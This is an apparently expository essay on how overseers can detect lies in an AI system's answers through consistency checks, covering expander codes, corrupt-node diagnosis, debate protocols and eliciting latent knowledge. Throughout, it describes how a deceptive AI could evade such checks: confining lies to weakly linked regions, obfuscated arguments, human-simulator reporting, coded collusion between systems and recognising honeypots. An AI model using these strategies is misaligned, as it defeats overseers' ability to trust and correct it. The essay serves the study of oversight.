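A liar cannot cancel anything in a relation that contains exactly one lie. Graph theorists call such a relation a *unique neighbour* of the lie set. To count them, suppose that every question takes part in d relations and that the lie set S touches N relations in total. If u of these contain exactly one lie, each of the other N − u contains at least two. The lies in S take part in relations d|S| times altogether, so

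d|S| ≥ u + 2(N − u), which gives u ≥ 2N − d|S|.

If the lies touch more than half of the d|S| relations they could touch, at least one relation contains a single lie and must break. The accountant's four false figures touch exactly half. Each belongs to two totals, so they could touch eight, but they touch four, and the formula gives 2 × 4 − 8 = 0.

When every relation involves exactly two questions, none can contain more than two lies, so the inequality becomes an equality. Then u is the cut around the lie set, and the formula agrees with the earlier count of contradictions.

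Michael Sipser and Daniel Spielman used this argument in *Expander Codes* in the 1990s to design error-correcting codes. Kopparty, Ron-Zewi and Saraf (2023) state it in general form in *Simple Constructions of Unique Neighbor Expanders from Error-correcting Codes*. If each question is in d relations, and every set S of up to δn questions touches at least (1 − ε)d|S| relations, then at least (1 − 2ε)d|S| of those relations contain exactly one question from S. With ε = 0.1, ten lies in 20 relations each would break at least 160 relations.

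Random arrangements have this property for small sets. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, proved that if each question takes part in at least seven randomly chosen relations, then almost always every sufficiently small set of lies breaks more relations than it has lies. If each relation involves three questions, the set can include up to one question in 900, which would be 11 lies among 10,000 questions. The proof applies only when the number of questions is large enough, but the true limit is probably higher than one in 900. A liar who wants to avoid all contradictions must then tell more lies than this, even if no answers are verified.

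Somewhat stronger expansion lets the overseer find the lies as well. If every small set S of answers touches more than three quarters of the maximum d|S| relations, then when S is the set of lies, more than d|S|/2 relations contain exactly one lie, so at least one lie has most of its relations broken. Sipser and Spielman's procedure repeatedly flips any answer with most of its relations broken. Each flip reduces the number of contradictions, and if there are few enough lies initially, the procedure ends with every answer correct.

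The argument needs relations that break whenever exactly one answer is false, but many ordinary relations don't. Suppose a company releases a product if and only if all three reviewers approve it, and it held one product back because two reviewers objected. If the system falsely says that one of those two approved, its answers still satisfy the relation.

### A very large lie can break a single relation

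In the random layout with two-way relations, large lies were the easiest to catch. When each relation links several questions, large lies can be hard to catch even if the relations have good expansion. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that a set of answers can be far from every consistent set and still break only one relation.

Suppose no relation in the collection is redundant, meaning that none follows from the others. Then for any relation, some set of answers breaks that one and satisfies all the rest. If these answers differed from the honest ones in only a few places, the unique-neighbour argument would give several broken relations. Only one is broken, so they must differ in many places. The same argument applies to any other consistent set of answers, so no small correction would make these answers consistent.

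As with trees, an overseer who checks 5% of the relations at random catches such a lie only 5% of the time, however many answers are false. On a chain of two-way relations, though, the relations along any stretch combine into a new relation between its two ends. If a chain of 10,000 questions contains one contradiction, the first and last answers will therefore be inconsistent. The overseer can ask the middle question to learn which half contains the contradiction, then keep halving in the same way, and find it with about 16 answers.

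Parity relations can also be added together. The sum of two is a third relation, which leaves out any question that appears in both. Because of expansion, an overseer can't add up thousands of relations to get a short one that covers them all. Ben-Sasson and colleagues showed that in their random collections, the sum of any large number of relations still involves a large number of questions. They also showed that every way of testing for parity relations amounts to checking sums of relations, even if the tester chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. An overseer who reads less than some fixed fraction of the answers has therefore tested only a small share of the relations, and will most likely miss the broken one.

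The random collections used in the proof have long relations, so the team cut them down to three answers each. A relation among eight answers becomes two relations among five if a new question asks for the parity of the first four. Repeating this splitting brings every relation down to three answers. None of the resulting relations is redundant, so the contradiction can still be in just one of them. Three particular answers then prove that something is false, but the overseer may have to read a fixed fraction of all the answers to find them. Relations between two answers never require this much reading, because Fischer and colleagues' test needs far fewer answers.

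The theorem describes what happens as the number of questions grows without limit, and the team did not try to optimise its constants. In their written version, each original relation combines about 10⁵¹ answers, and the fixed fraction is less than one answer in 10²⁶. The theorem gives no direct result for 10,000 questions. The logic about non-redundant relations applies to collections of any size, though how large the lie must be depends on the collection.

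The number of times each answer appears also matters. *Testing Properties of Constraint-Graphs* finds that collections of either-or conditions are always testable if each answer appears at most twice. This can fail when answers appear three times, and the paper cites the formulas of Ben-Sasson and colleagues as the reason.

### Redundant relations as a remedy

Ben-Sasson, Guruswami and colleagues later proved a bound that does apply to 10,000 questions, in *Locally Testable Codes Require Redundant Testers* (2009). Suppose the overseer checks one relation at a time, chosen at random from a collection with no redundancy, and each relation involves at most q answers. Let k be the number of answers that the relations leave free, which is the number of questions minus the number of relations. Then some badly inconsistent set of answers escapes each check with probability at least 1 − q/k. A set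 is badly inconsistent if the number of corrections it needs is at least a third of the smallest number of answers by which two consistent sets differ.

With 10,000 questions and 5,000 non-redundant relations among six answers each, k is 5,000. A single check catches that set of answers at most 0.12% of the time, and 100 checks catch it at most about 11% of the time. Checking some relations more often than others doesn't raise these limits.

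The overseer therefore needs many redundant relations. The same team showed that when the relations leave a fixed share of the answers free, the number of redundant relations must grow in proportion to the number of questions. It need not grow faster. The overseer can test any testable collection with at most three times as many relations as a non-redundant collection would have, although each check may have to read more answers.

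The useful redundant relations involve few answers but follow only from combining a fixed share of all the basic relations. For example, a relation between the two ends of a long chain involves just two answers but depends on every relation along the chain. But if the overseer combines two neighbouring relations, checking the result reveals little that checking those two would not.

*Locally Testable Codes with constant rate, distance, and locality* (2021) announced that parity relations can leave a fixed share of the answers free, keep the consistent sets of answers far apart, and still allow testing with a fixed number of answers. This had been an open question for many years, and experts had changed their minds about it more than once, according to the paper. Randomly chosen relations don't have all three properties. The full proof, in *Good Locally Testable Codes* by Dinur, Evra and colleagues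 (2022), gives an explicit construction in which the chance that a test fails is at least proportional to the share of answers that would have to change to make the set consistent. Two-way expanders have the same guarantee, but without verified answers they allow only two consistent sets.

Sipser and Spielman placed the answers on the links of an expander, with a condition at every point. Dinur and colleagues place them on squares, each bounded by four links. The squares that meet at a point form a small table, and every row and column of that table must satisfy the same condition. The redundancy comes from the overlap between rows and columns. Similarly, the row totals and column totals in a budget must add up to the same grand total, so the last of these relations follows from the others.

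The squares and the conditions have to fit together exactly, which is possible in a mathematical construction but usually not when an overseer is questioning an AI about its work. The overseer can add redundancy on a smaller scale by asking the AI to work out the same quantity in different ways. Whether this combines enough of the basic relations to expose a very large lie depends on the questions, and no general answer follows from the theorems on codes.

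## When no answer can be verified

If no answer can be verified, a system can invert every answer in a connected question graph without creating a contradiction. The overseer can see only which answers support or contradict each other, and needs some other reason to trust one group over another. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted a computer's parts to test each other even though any of them might be broken.

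### Machines that test each other

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, described a system as a set of units, some of which test others. A working unit reports correctly on the units it tests, while a faulty unit can report anything. Later papers call the units *truthful* or *corrupt* *nodes* and let the corrupt ones coordinate their reports. The overseer sees every report and knows only that at most t nodes are corrupt.

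Suppose five nodes stand in a circle and each tests the next. If only node 1 is corrupt, node 5 accuses it, and nodes 2, 3 and 4 vouch for the nodes they test. An overseer who knows that at most one node is corrupt can identify node 1. If two might be corrupt, the overseer can still identify node 1 from the same reports, but can't tell whether node 2 is corrupt too, because only node 1 tests it and a corrupt node 2 could vouch for node 3 just as a truthful one would.

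To identify every corrupt node when up to t nodes may be corrupt, the overseer needs at least t testers for each node. With fewer, all of a node's testers might be corrupt, leaving no reliable report about it. The system must also have at least 2t + 1 nodes. If half the nodes could be corrupt, they could vouch for each other and accuse the other half, and the reports would look the same whichever half was truthful. Hakimi and Amin showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974) that these two conditions are sufficient if no two nodes test each other.

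Identifying every corrupt node takes many tests, at least 10 million if 1,000 of 10,000 nodes are corrupt. If each point in the running example were a node that tested its 20 neighbours, there would be 200,000 tests, and the overseer could be sure of finding every corrupt node only if at most 20 were corrupt.

Finding one corrupt node takes far fewer tests than finding all of them. Preparata and colleagues arranged n nodes in a circle, each testing the next, and had 2t − 2 of them also test one chosen node. For 14 nodes, up to six of them corrupt (t = 6), this takes 24 tests, while finding every corrupt node takes at least 84. An engineer can then replace the corrupt node and test again.

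### Classifying almost every node

Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2018), in *Corruption Detection on Networks*, asked how much an overseer could learn from a sparse set of tests if a few nodes could remain unclassified. They call a graph of n nodes a *δ-good expander*, for δ below 1/8, if it meets two conditions:

- Every set of at most 2δn nodes has more neighbours outside the set than it has members.
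- At least one link joins any set of δn or more nodes to any set of n/4 or more.

Random graphs meet both conditions if each node has enough links, a number proportional to 1/δ. By the theorem, if linked nodes test each other and truthful nodes outnumber corrupt ones, even by one, the overseer can classify more than (1 − δ)n nodes with certainty.

The proof starts by keeping only the links whose two ends vouch for each other. These links divide the nodes into components. Because a truthful node vouches only for truthful nodes, the nodes in each component are either all truthful or all corrupt.

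Linked truthful nodes always vouch for each other, so in a good expander nearly all truthful nodes are in one component. If more than δn truthful nodes were outside the largest truthful component, we could divide the truthful nodes into two groups with no link between them, one with at least δn nodes and the other with more than n/4. The second condition rules out such a division.

If more than (1/2 + δ)n nodes are truthful, this component contains over half of all nodes. There are too few corrupt nodes to fill it, so the overseer can believe its members' reports. The second condition also implies that fewer than δn nodes have no neighbour in the component, and the overseer can classify all the others from its members' reports.

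If the truthful nodes have only a bare majority, the truthful component may contain just under half the nodes, and the corrupt nodes may form another component nearly as large. The overseer then tries to extend each into a camp of more than half the nodes by adding smaller components. A camp cannot include two components with a link between them, because truthful nodes at both ends of that link would have vouched for each other.

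Only the truthful camp can reach a majority this way. If both camps contained more than half the nodes, they would overlap. The overlap would contain at most 2δn nodes, so by the first condition it would have more neighbours than members, and those neighbours couldn't belong to either camp. More nodes would then be left out of both camps than counted twice, which is impossible if both camps are majorities.

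Extending the camps can take exponential time. Alon and colleagues proved that, even on good expanders, it is NP-hard to tell whether the reports are consistent with a clear truthful majority or only with a clear truthful minority. In their hard cases, some nodes accuse all their neighbours. Finding how many of these nodes could be truthful means finding the largest group with no two members linked, which is a standard NP-hard problem. If the number of truthful nodes exceeds half the total by more than δn, the overseer only has to find the largest component, which is fast.

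The published version, *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2020), limits how many nodes the overseer leaves unclassified on the best expanders with d links per node, where d is at least 100. The number of unclassified corrupt nodes is at most 32/d times the total number of corrupt nodes, and the same limit applies to unclassified truthful nodes. With 100 links per node and 1,000 corrupt nodes, up to 320 nodes of each type can remain unclassified. With the same number of links and three or fewer corrupt nodes, the limit is below one, so the overseer classifies every node. The theorem doesn't cover the random layout, which has only 20 links per node.

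Some gap is unavoidable, because the overseer can never classify a node whose neighbours are all corrupt. With 20 links per node, 21 corrupt nodes are enough to hide one corrupt node, because 20 of them can surround the other. If the overseer knows exactly how many nodes are corrupt, 41 are enough, because 40 of them can surround two nodes, one truthful and one corrupt, and the overseer can't tell which is which.

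### Hiding every truthful node

On a graph with poor expansion, a small minority of corrupt nodes can prevent the overseer from identifying even one truthful node. Suppose 10,000 nodes form a square grid, 100 by 100, and each tests its immediate neighbours. Four evenly spaced rows and four evenly spaced columns contain 784 nodes and divide the rest into 25 blocks of at most 400 nodes each.

Suppose the nodes in those rows and columns are corrupt and accuse all their neighbours. One block is also corrupt, and its members vouch for each other and accuse the rows and columns around them. The truthful blocks produce exactly the same reports, so any of the 25 blocks could be the corrupt one. The overseer therefore cannot be certain about any block, although at least 8,816 nodes are truthful.

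Alon and colleagues proved in general that if removing at most εn of a graph's n nodes leaves only pieces of at most εn nodes each, the overseer may be unable to identify a single truthful node, even when at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the nodes are truthful. This applies to every large *planar* graph, one that can be drawn on paper without links crossing, and the share of corrupt nodes needed to prevent identification shrinks as the graph grows.

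Most graphs are neither excellent expanders nor planar. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2019) defines m(G), for any graph G, as the smallest number of corrupt nodes that can prevent every truthful node from being identified with certainty. The paper estimates m(G) by removing some nodes and adding the number removed to the size of the largest connected piece left. The smallest such total, over all choices of removed nodes, is between m(G) and 2m(G).

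The table applies this to several layouts of 10,000 nodes. On the ring, removing 32 runs of ten nodes (320 nodes) leaves pieces of at most 303 nodes, for a total of 623. In the clustered layout, removing one end of each of the 200 links between clusters leaves pieces of at most 100 nodes. The figure for the random layout combines their lower bound with the eigenvalue λ = 8.72.

| Layout | Corrupt nodes needed to hide every truthful node |
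|---|---|
| Random | at least about 1,900 |
| Square grid | at most 1,184 |
| Ring | at most 623 |
| Clusters | at most 300 |
| One hub with 9,999 outer nodes | 2 |

Jin and colleagues also give a fast way to find a truthful node when at most m(G)/2 are corrupt. Whenever one of two linked nodes accuses the other, the overseer removes both, which removes at least one corrupt node. When no accusations remain, the largest component is truthful.

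Choosing which nodes to corrupt is harder. If a standard conjecture about small sets in graphs is true, no fast method can always find a set that hides every truthful node and is within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. A fast method can find such a set within a factor proportional to log n of the smallest size.

The result gives an overseer limited reassurance, because it concerns the hardest graphs. In a ring or a set of clusters, it is easy to see where to cut. Jin and colleagues note that real auditing networks may also be easy to corrupt, for example when a few powerful agencies are audited only by each other.

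### Truthful nodes that make mistakes

All these theorems assume that truthful nodes never err. *Noisy Corruption Detection* (Alweiss, 2019) instead assumes that each report from a truthful node is wrong with a fixed probability, independently each time the overseer asks. The overseer can then repeat a question and take the majority answer. On an expander with a fixed number of links per node, about n log n queries are enough to classify most nodes, even with a bare majority of truthful ones.

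If truthful nodes outnumber corrupt ones by much less than √n, the overseer can't manage with fewer queries. Corrupt nodes can answer wrongly as often as truthful nodes answer correctly, so the overseer sees two camps and can identify the truthful one only by its size. With too few queries, some nodes give and receive only noise, and corrupt nodes are about as likely as truthful ones to be the majority of the rest. When truthful nodes have a larger lead, such as 55% to 45%, a number of queries proportional to n is enough on a suitable expander.

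Much of the later work on fault diagnosis restricts which sets of nodes can be faulty together. Good-neighbour diagnosis, the subject of *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025), assumes that every working node has at least g working neighbours. *The Component Diagnosability of General Networks* (2021) considers faults that split the network into a given number of pieces. Such restrictions let engineers diagnose more faults with the same tests. They are reasonable for hardware that fails by chance, but an adversary has no reason to follow them.

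### When the nodes are answers

The nodes could stand for a system's answers or for separate AI systems that audit each other. If they are answers joined by two-way relations, the overseer learns more than in the fault-diagnosis model, where two nodes that report each other as corrupt may both be corrupt. When two answers break a correct two-way relation, exactly one of them is a lie.

Jin and colleagues mention earlier work that assumes corrupt nodes always vouch for each other, which lets an overseer who has identified one node identify all the rest. For two-way relations, two false answers always fit together, so the assumption holds whatever the liar's strategy.

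A spanning tree of correct relations is enough to separate the lies from the honest answers, but not to tell which group is which. If most answers are honest, the smaller group contains the lies, so an honest majority can replace one verified answer. This requires no expansion and exposes every lie, even if there is only one.

Some such assumption is necessary. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026), which studies how to find the corrupted part of a network, notes that the honest part may have exactly the same structure.

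Honest answers have to be the majority among the questions the overseer asks. Suppose the engineer with six questions cannot check the backup folder or the invoice. If the agent lies only about the tests, the answers split into camps of one and five, and the engineer correctly picks out the lie. If the agent also lies about the log, the machine and the charge, the split is four to two. An engineer who trusts the majority would then conclude that the tests ran and that the two honest answers, about the backup and the invoice, were false.

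A guarantee from training, such as the earlier limit of ten false answers in 10,000, could justify the assumption. With that guarantee and a connected graph of correct two-way relations, the overseer can identify the false answers wherever the system puts them.

The guarantee also rules out large cover-ups. When every question has 20 relations, any set of one to ten lies leaves at least 20 contradictions, by the earlier count, even in the clustered layout. But the guarantee must hold for these particular questions, and a system that behaved differently after training might break it.

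One-way relations weaken this method. A broken implication, like an accusation, shows that at least one of two answers is false, but an unbroken one doesn't show that the answers are both true or both false. The employee who admits everything except attending the meeting gives four honest answers out of five, and her lie contradicts none of them, so knowing that most of her answers are honest doesn't help her manager find it.

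### When the nodes are separate AI systems

The fault-diagnosis model fits more closely if each node is an instance of an AI system that audits the work of other instances. But the model then makes the very strong assumption that a truthful instance will notice whenever an instance it audits is corrupt, even if that instance tells only one lie in 10,000 answers. The theorems therefore assume that truthful auditors can detect a single lie, which is what the overseer wanted to achieve.

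Alweiss's version allows mistakes only if they are independent, but a well-constructed lie might fool the same auditor every time, and other instances of the same model too. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that honest auditors may be unable to judge their neighbours accurately, and that truthful nodes may not be in the majority.

The assumption of a truthful majority is also hard to justify for copies of one model. They have the same training, so whatever leads one copy to lie in a given situation will probably lead most of the others to lie too. Adding copies therefore provides little evidence that most are truthful. Models from different developers would be more independent, though similar training data could still give them similar faults.

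Even if all the assumptions hold, classifying almost every node may not protect against one harmful lie, because the theorem limits how many nodes remain unclassified but the adversary influences which ones. Suppose only one of 10,000 instances reports on whether a new model is safe to deploy. With 20 auditors per instance, 21 corrupt instances can keep its status hidden, and the overseer gains little from classifying the rest.

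An overseer who can order more tests can have an instance already classified as truthful audit the ones still in doubt, but can't change how questions relate to each other. If a question has no informative relation to the others, knowing that every other answer is honest doesn't reveal whether its answer is a lie.

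## Regions where a lie can stay consistent

Some questions have only a few relations that lead towards a verified answer, and others have none. The system can cover up a lie about such a question by cutting it off from every verified answer, which leaves almost no contradictions. The table lists examples of questions that an engineer might ask a coding agent, with the fewest contradictions that a cover-up can leave for each.

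| Weak region | Example question | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| A question with few relations | Did the program print a warning? | 1 |
| A cluster with few outgoing links | Did the script delete any survey responses? | 4 |
| A part with no verified answer | Did the deleted prototype pass its tests? | 0 |
| A private fact | Will you follow these rules when nobody is checking? | 0 until the system acts |
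| Relations that nobody can find | Does this 617-digit number have a factor in this range? | 0 that anyone can find |

Suppose the program prints a warning if and only if one of its libraries is out of date, and nobody saved the output. The question about the warning then has only one relation, so a lie about it breaks at most that one.

The question about survey responses may have 20 relations, most of them to other questions about the same project. If only four relations lead out of the project and the engineer can verify nothing inside it, the agent can falsify its answers about the whole project and leave four contradictions, as in the clustered layout.

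The developers deleted the prototype and its logs, so they have nothing left to check. The agent can invert all its answers about the prototype together, however densely the questions are linked.

### Private facts

Questions about a system's intentions are mostly linked to each other. A system that plans to break a rule also has a reason and expects a result, and it can lie about all three together. In the few links to public facts, the fact implies the intention, but the intention doesn't imply the fact. For example, if the system copied its own files to an outside server, that would imply it had intended to, but the intention alone implies nothing an overseer can see today. To expose a false denial, the overseer needs a verified "yes" answer that implies the intention, and none exists until the system acts. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection about an AI that lied about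 its goals.

An overseer can try to make the act happen sooner by staging an opportunity to misbehave, known as a honeypot. UK AISI lists honeypots among the evidence that could supplement its safety case. If the system misbehaves, the overseer gets the verified yes. The overseer learns much less if the system declines, because it may have recognised the test.

The overseer may also be able to manage without answers about the AI's motives. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) concentrate on questions about the outside world and leave out what the AI is trying to do. They think there is a good chance that this is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. An overseer who learns that a plan would disable a camera can reject the plan without knowing why the AI proposed it. Questions about cameras also have many more links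 to other questions than questions about motives do.

### Relations that nobody can find

Some false answers conflict with facts that anyone could check if they knew which ones to look at. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

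They gave a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. To defend A, the debater picks another unsettled statement, B, and claims both "if B, then A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, both of these claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true.

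The debater can defend every new claim in the same way, splitting each true claim into two true ones and each false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 final claims and exactly one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The false claims form a single chain of 11 claims, from F to the false final claim, and they are consistent with everything else the debater has said.

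A second example shows that a lie can be hard to find even when a simple check would expose it. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers, is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can prove that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and denies that any range contains a factor. Exactly one denial is false. Dividing RSA-2048 by the factor in that range would expose the lie, but no known method can find that factor on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

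The honest debater can only reply that one of the denials must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test works, and the judge cannot easily tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge might accept that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof. In their physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike. Even the honest ones ran to about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the right side. However, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes.

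### Arguments that survive a few flaws

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw if there were one. Such a search can work if the argument is short, or if it is built so that its conclusion can be wrong only when the argument has many flaws.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported one. If the debater instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and a random check might have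 only a 2% chance of finding it.

The gap widens when each statement about a paper depends on further evidence. With five rounds and 99 sub-claims at each split, there are about 9.5 billion final claims. If every round has a two-thirds majority, the opponent can reach a false final claim at least once in about 4⁵, or 1,024, attempts. If every round is decided by 50 to 49, reaching one could take 50⁵, or more than 300 million, attempts.

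In Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater loses if the opponent shows that their argument is too sensitive to single errors. Li and colleagues also proved that this limit is unavoidable for any protocol that can only query human judgements and has no information about how those judgements relate. Any such protocol needs a number of queries of the same order as theirs to find the flawed sub-claim. A question graph can supply the missing information, provided that the overseer can find the relations.

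*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes an earlier protocol that uses probabilities to handle fragile arguments. One debater, the prover, makes the sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. If one of 1,000 sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 0.1% chance of being false. The prover earns a reward only by showing where an estimate is badly wrong, and it can't do that if it can't find the false sub-claim either. However, the prover can also lose with a correct argument if the argument depends on every sub-claim being true.

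A prover can make a fragile argument sturdier by collecting many pieces of evidence for each claim, but only if the pieces are independent. If all 66 papers relied on the same faulty dataset, that dataset would undermine them all. The protocol does not check for independence, so the overseer has to establish it some other way. Barnes and Christiano also doubted that every important decision has an argument that is short or sturdy enough.

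### Terms that change meaning

A debater can also remove a relation by changing what a word means, as UK AISI warned in its safety-case sketch. Suppose a debater argues that a new model is safe to deploy because reliable models are safe and this model is reliable. The debater uses "reliable" to mean "gives correct answers" when defending the first statement and "gives the same answer every time" when defending the second. Each statement may be true under its own definition, so a judge who sees only one of them finds nothing wrong.

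Cross-examination restores the missing relation. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the protocol saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. If the copy defines "reliable" as correct, the opponent attacks the claim that this model is reliable. If it defines "reliable" as repeatable, the opponent attacks the claim that reliable models are safe. If copies from different parts of the debate give different definitions, the opponent quotes both to the judge.

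Barnes and Christiano could not save copies of their human debaters, so they suggested putting these questions to a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. AI debaters can be copied, but a copy may not have worked out every detail it is later asked about. UK AISI saw this difficulty in its own proposal to use a saved copy to decide which of a judge's answers to reject. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, since a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can answer every question about the argument consistently.

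### A false account that fits every check

The hardest lie to expose is a complete false account that agrees with all the verified answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot follow everything the system does. Some of its actions might let a thief swap the diamond or tamper with the camera. The owner uses simple cases, in which people know what happened, to train the system to answer questions about the vault.

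Two ways of answering would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the same footage. The two agree whenever people judge correctly. If a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe.

Suppose the owner asks whether the video shows the diamond, whether anyone tampered with the camera, and whether the diamond is in the vault. The owner can verify only the first answer, which is yes. One relation links all three answers: if the video shows the diamond and nobody tampered with the camera, then the diamond is in the vault. After a theft, the honest answers are yes, yes and no. The human simulator answers yes, no and yes. Its last two answers are false, but the three together still satisfy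 the relation, so they don't contradict each other.

An owner who left out the question about tampering would do even worse. The relation "the video shows the diamond if and only if it is in the vault" is usually true, but it is false after this theft, so only the honest answers would violate it.

Adding ten cameras adds ten questions about tampering. If the thief fools all the cameras, the system has to give ten more false answers, but its answers are still consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than powerful systems learn to fool them.

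### The consistent-fiction objection

Philosophers raise the same problem for coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs, because the parts of a consistent fiction also fit together. Moritz Schlick argued in 1934 that the related view that truth itself is coherence would make a well-constructed fairy tale as true as a historical report. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report made a similar point about ideologies, in which people defend each wrong belief with others.

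Christiano and colleagues suspect that a system trained on consistency checks can always find some way to cheat. If it couldn't, consistency alone would be enough to determine what is true, but people also choose between consistent stories by preferring simple explanations that have worked before. That preference doesn't always favour the truth, because when a doctored video hides the theft of a diamond, it is simpler to believe that the camera works and the diamond is safe.

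They also suspect that cheating may take much less computation than answering honestly. To look consistent, a system mainly needs to know how people reason, whereas to answer honestly it must translate its own complicated picture of the vault. They call this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still make honest answers much easier to produce than false ones.

Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in the 1980s, replied to the fiction objection that justified beliefs must keep fitting new observations, which an invented story will normally fail to do. An overseer can apply this by recording the system's answers before choosing what to verify. Christiano and colleagues also point out that a moving picture put in place of the real scene could show anything, so someone has to work to make it look normal. That work may leave traces the overseer can ask about,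 such as a purchase or a gap in a log. But a human simulator can keep passing new checks for as long as a successful thief controls what the overseer sees.

Another reply is to train several systems to report on the vault and trust what they agree on. C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses tell the same story without having conferred, their agreement is strong evidence for it. But human simulators would agree too, because they all imitate the same human judgement. Their agreement would show what a person would believe about the vault, which the owner already knows.

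### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes, and counterexamples to all the main types of proposal. Several of the proposed methods require certain relations between answers, and the counterexamples show how a false account could satisfy those relations.

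One proposal is to link similar situations. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. Raising the screen takes one second in the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt, so the tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator's answer changes from "missing" to "safe". An overseer could penalise such a jump, much as a tolerance limits the gap between related probabilities.

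The method depends on recognising which situations are similar. Comparing the system's internal states can fail if those states work like sentences, because adding "not" changes a sentence only slightly but greatly changes what it describes. Honest answers would then differ sharply between similar internal states, and the penalty could favour the human simulator.

Another proposal is to change the system's internal state until its answer to one question flips, then check whether its other answers change sensibly. A dishonest reporter could detect the interference and treat it as an instruction to imagine a different situation. It would then give the answers a person would expect in that situation and pass every consistency test.

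A third proposal rewards answers that help another AI system with its work, since true answers should be more useful than guesses. But the two systems could use false answers as a code. Requiring consistent answers makes this harder, unless some questions are unrelated to the rest, such as ARC's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. An overseer can avoid questions that are so obviously irrelevant, but the answer to whether someone tampered with a camera can be just as unconstrained when the footage fits either answer.

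Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method whose feedback depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly reward true answers about it. A system that learned to say what its evaluators would believe could earn as much reward as an honest one.

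The theorem rules out certainty, so it doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator. It also doesn't rule out evidence from inside the system. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could still usually recover the correct answers. If such readings were reliable enough, an overseer could use them as verified answers in parts of the graph that have none. However, the researchers trained these errors in deliberately, and a system that had learned to simulate people might not represent the truth in a form that a simple classifier can read.

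### Finding weak regions

A computer can find weak regions in advance if the overseer knows the relations and they are all two-way. Ralph Gomory and T. C. Hu showed in 1961 how to build a single tree, the *minimum-cut tree*, that summarises the smallest cut between every pair of points. Each link in the tree has a number, and the smallest number on the path between two points is the size of the smallest cut that separates them. Building the tree for 10,000 questions takes 9,999 minimum-cut calculations, rather than one for each of the almost 50 million pairs.

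In the engineer's graph of six questions, the backup folder and the invoice merge into one verified point. The tree links the question about the tests to those about the log, the machine and the charge, with each link numbered 3. A fourth link, numbered 2, joins the question about the tests to the verified point. Every path from an unverified question to the verified point uses that fourth link, so a lie about any of them has a cover-up with two contradictions. Removing the link separates all four unverified questions from the verified point, so the cover-up includes all four.

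For the clustered layout, if the clusters are well connected internally and to each other, the tree has 9,900 links labeled 20 and 99 labeled 4. Removing the links labeled 4 separates the clusters. On the ring, every link in the tree is labeled 20, because the smallest cut between any two questions isolates one of them. The tree therefore does not show that the system can lie about 5,000 questions in a row and leave only 110 contradictions.

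*Spectral partitioning* finds regions like this, which have few outgoing links for their size. It sorts the questions by their values in the eigenvector for the second eigenvalue, λ, tries every split of the sorted list, and keeps the one with the fewest links between the two parts per question in the smaller part. On the ring, the values rise and fall once around the circle, so splitting the sorted list in the middle gives a block of 5,000 neighbouring questions.

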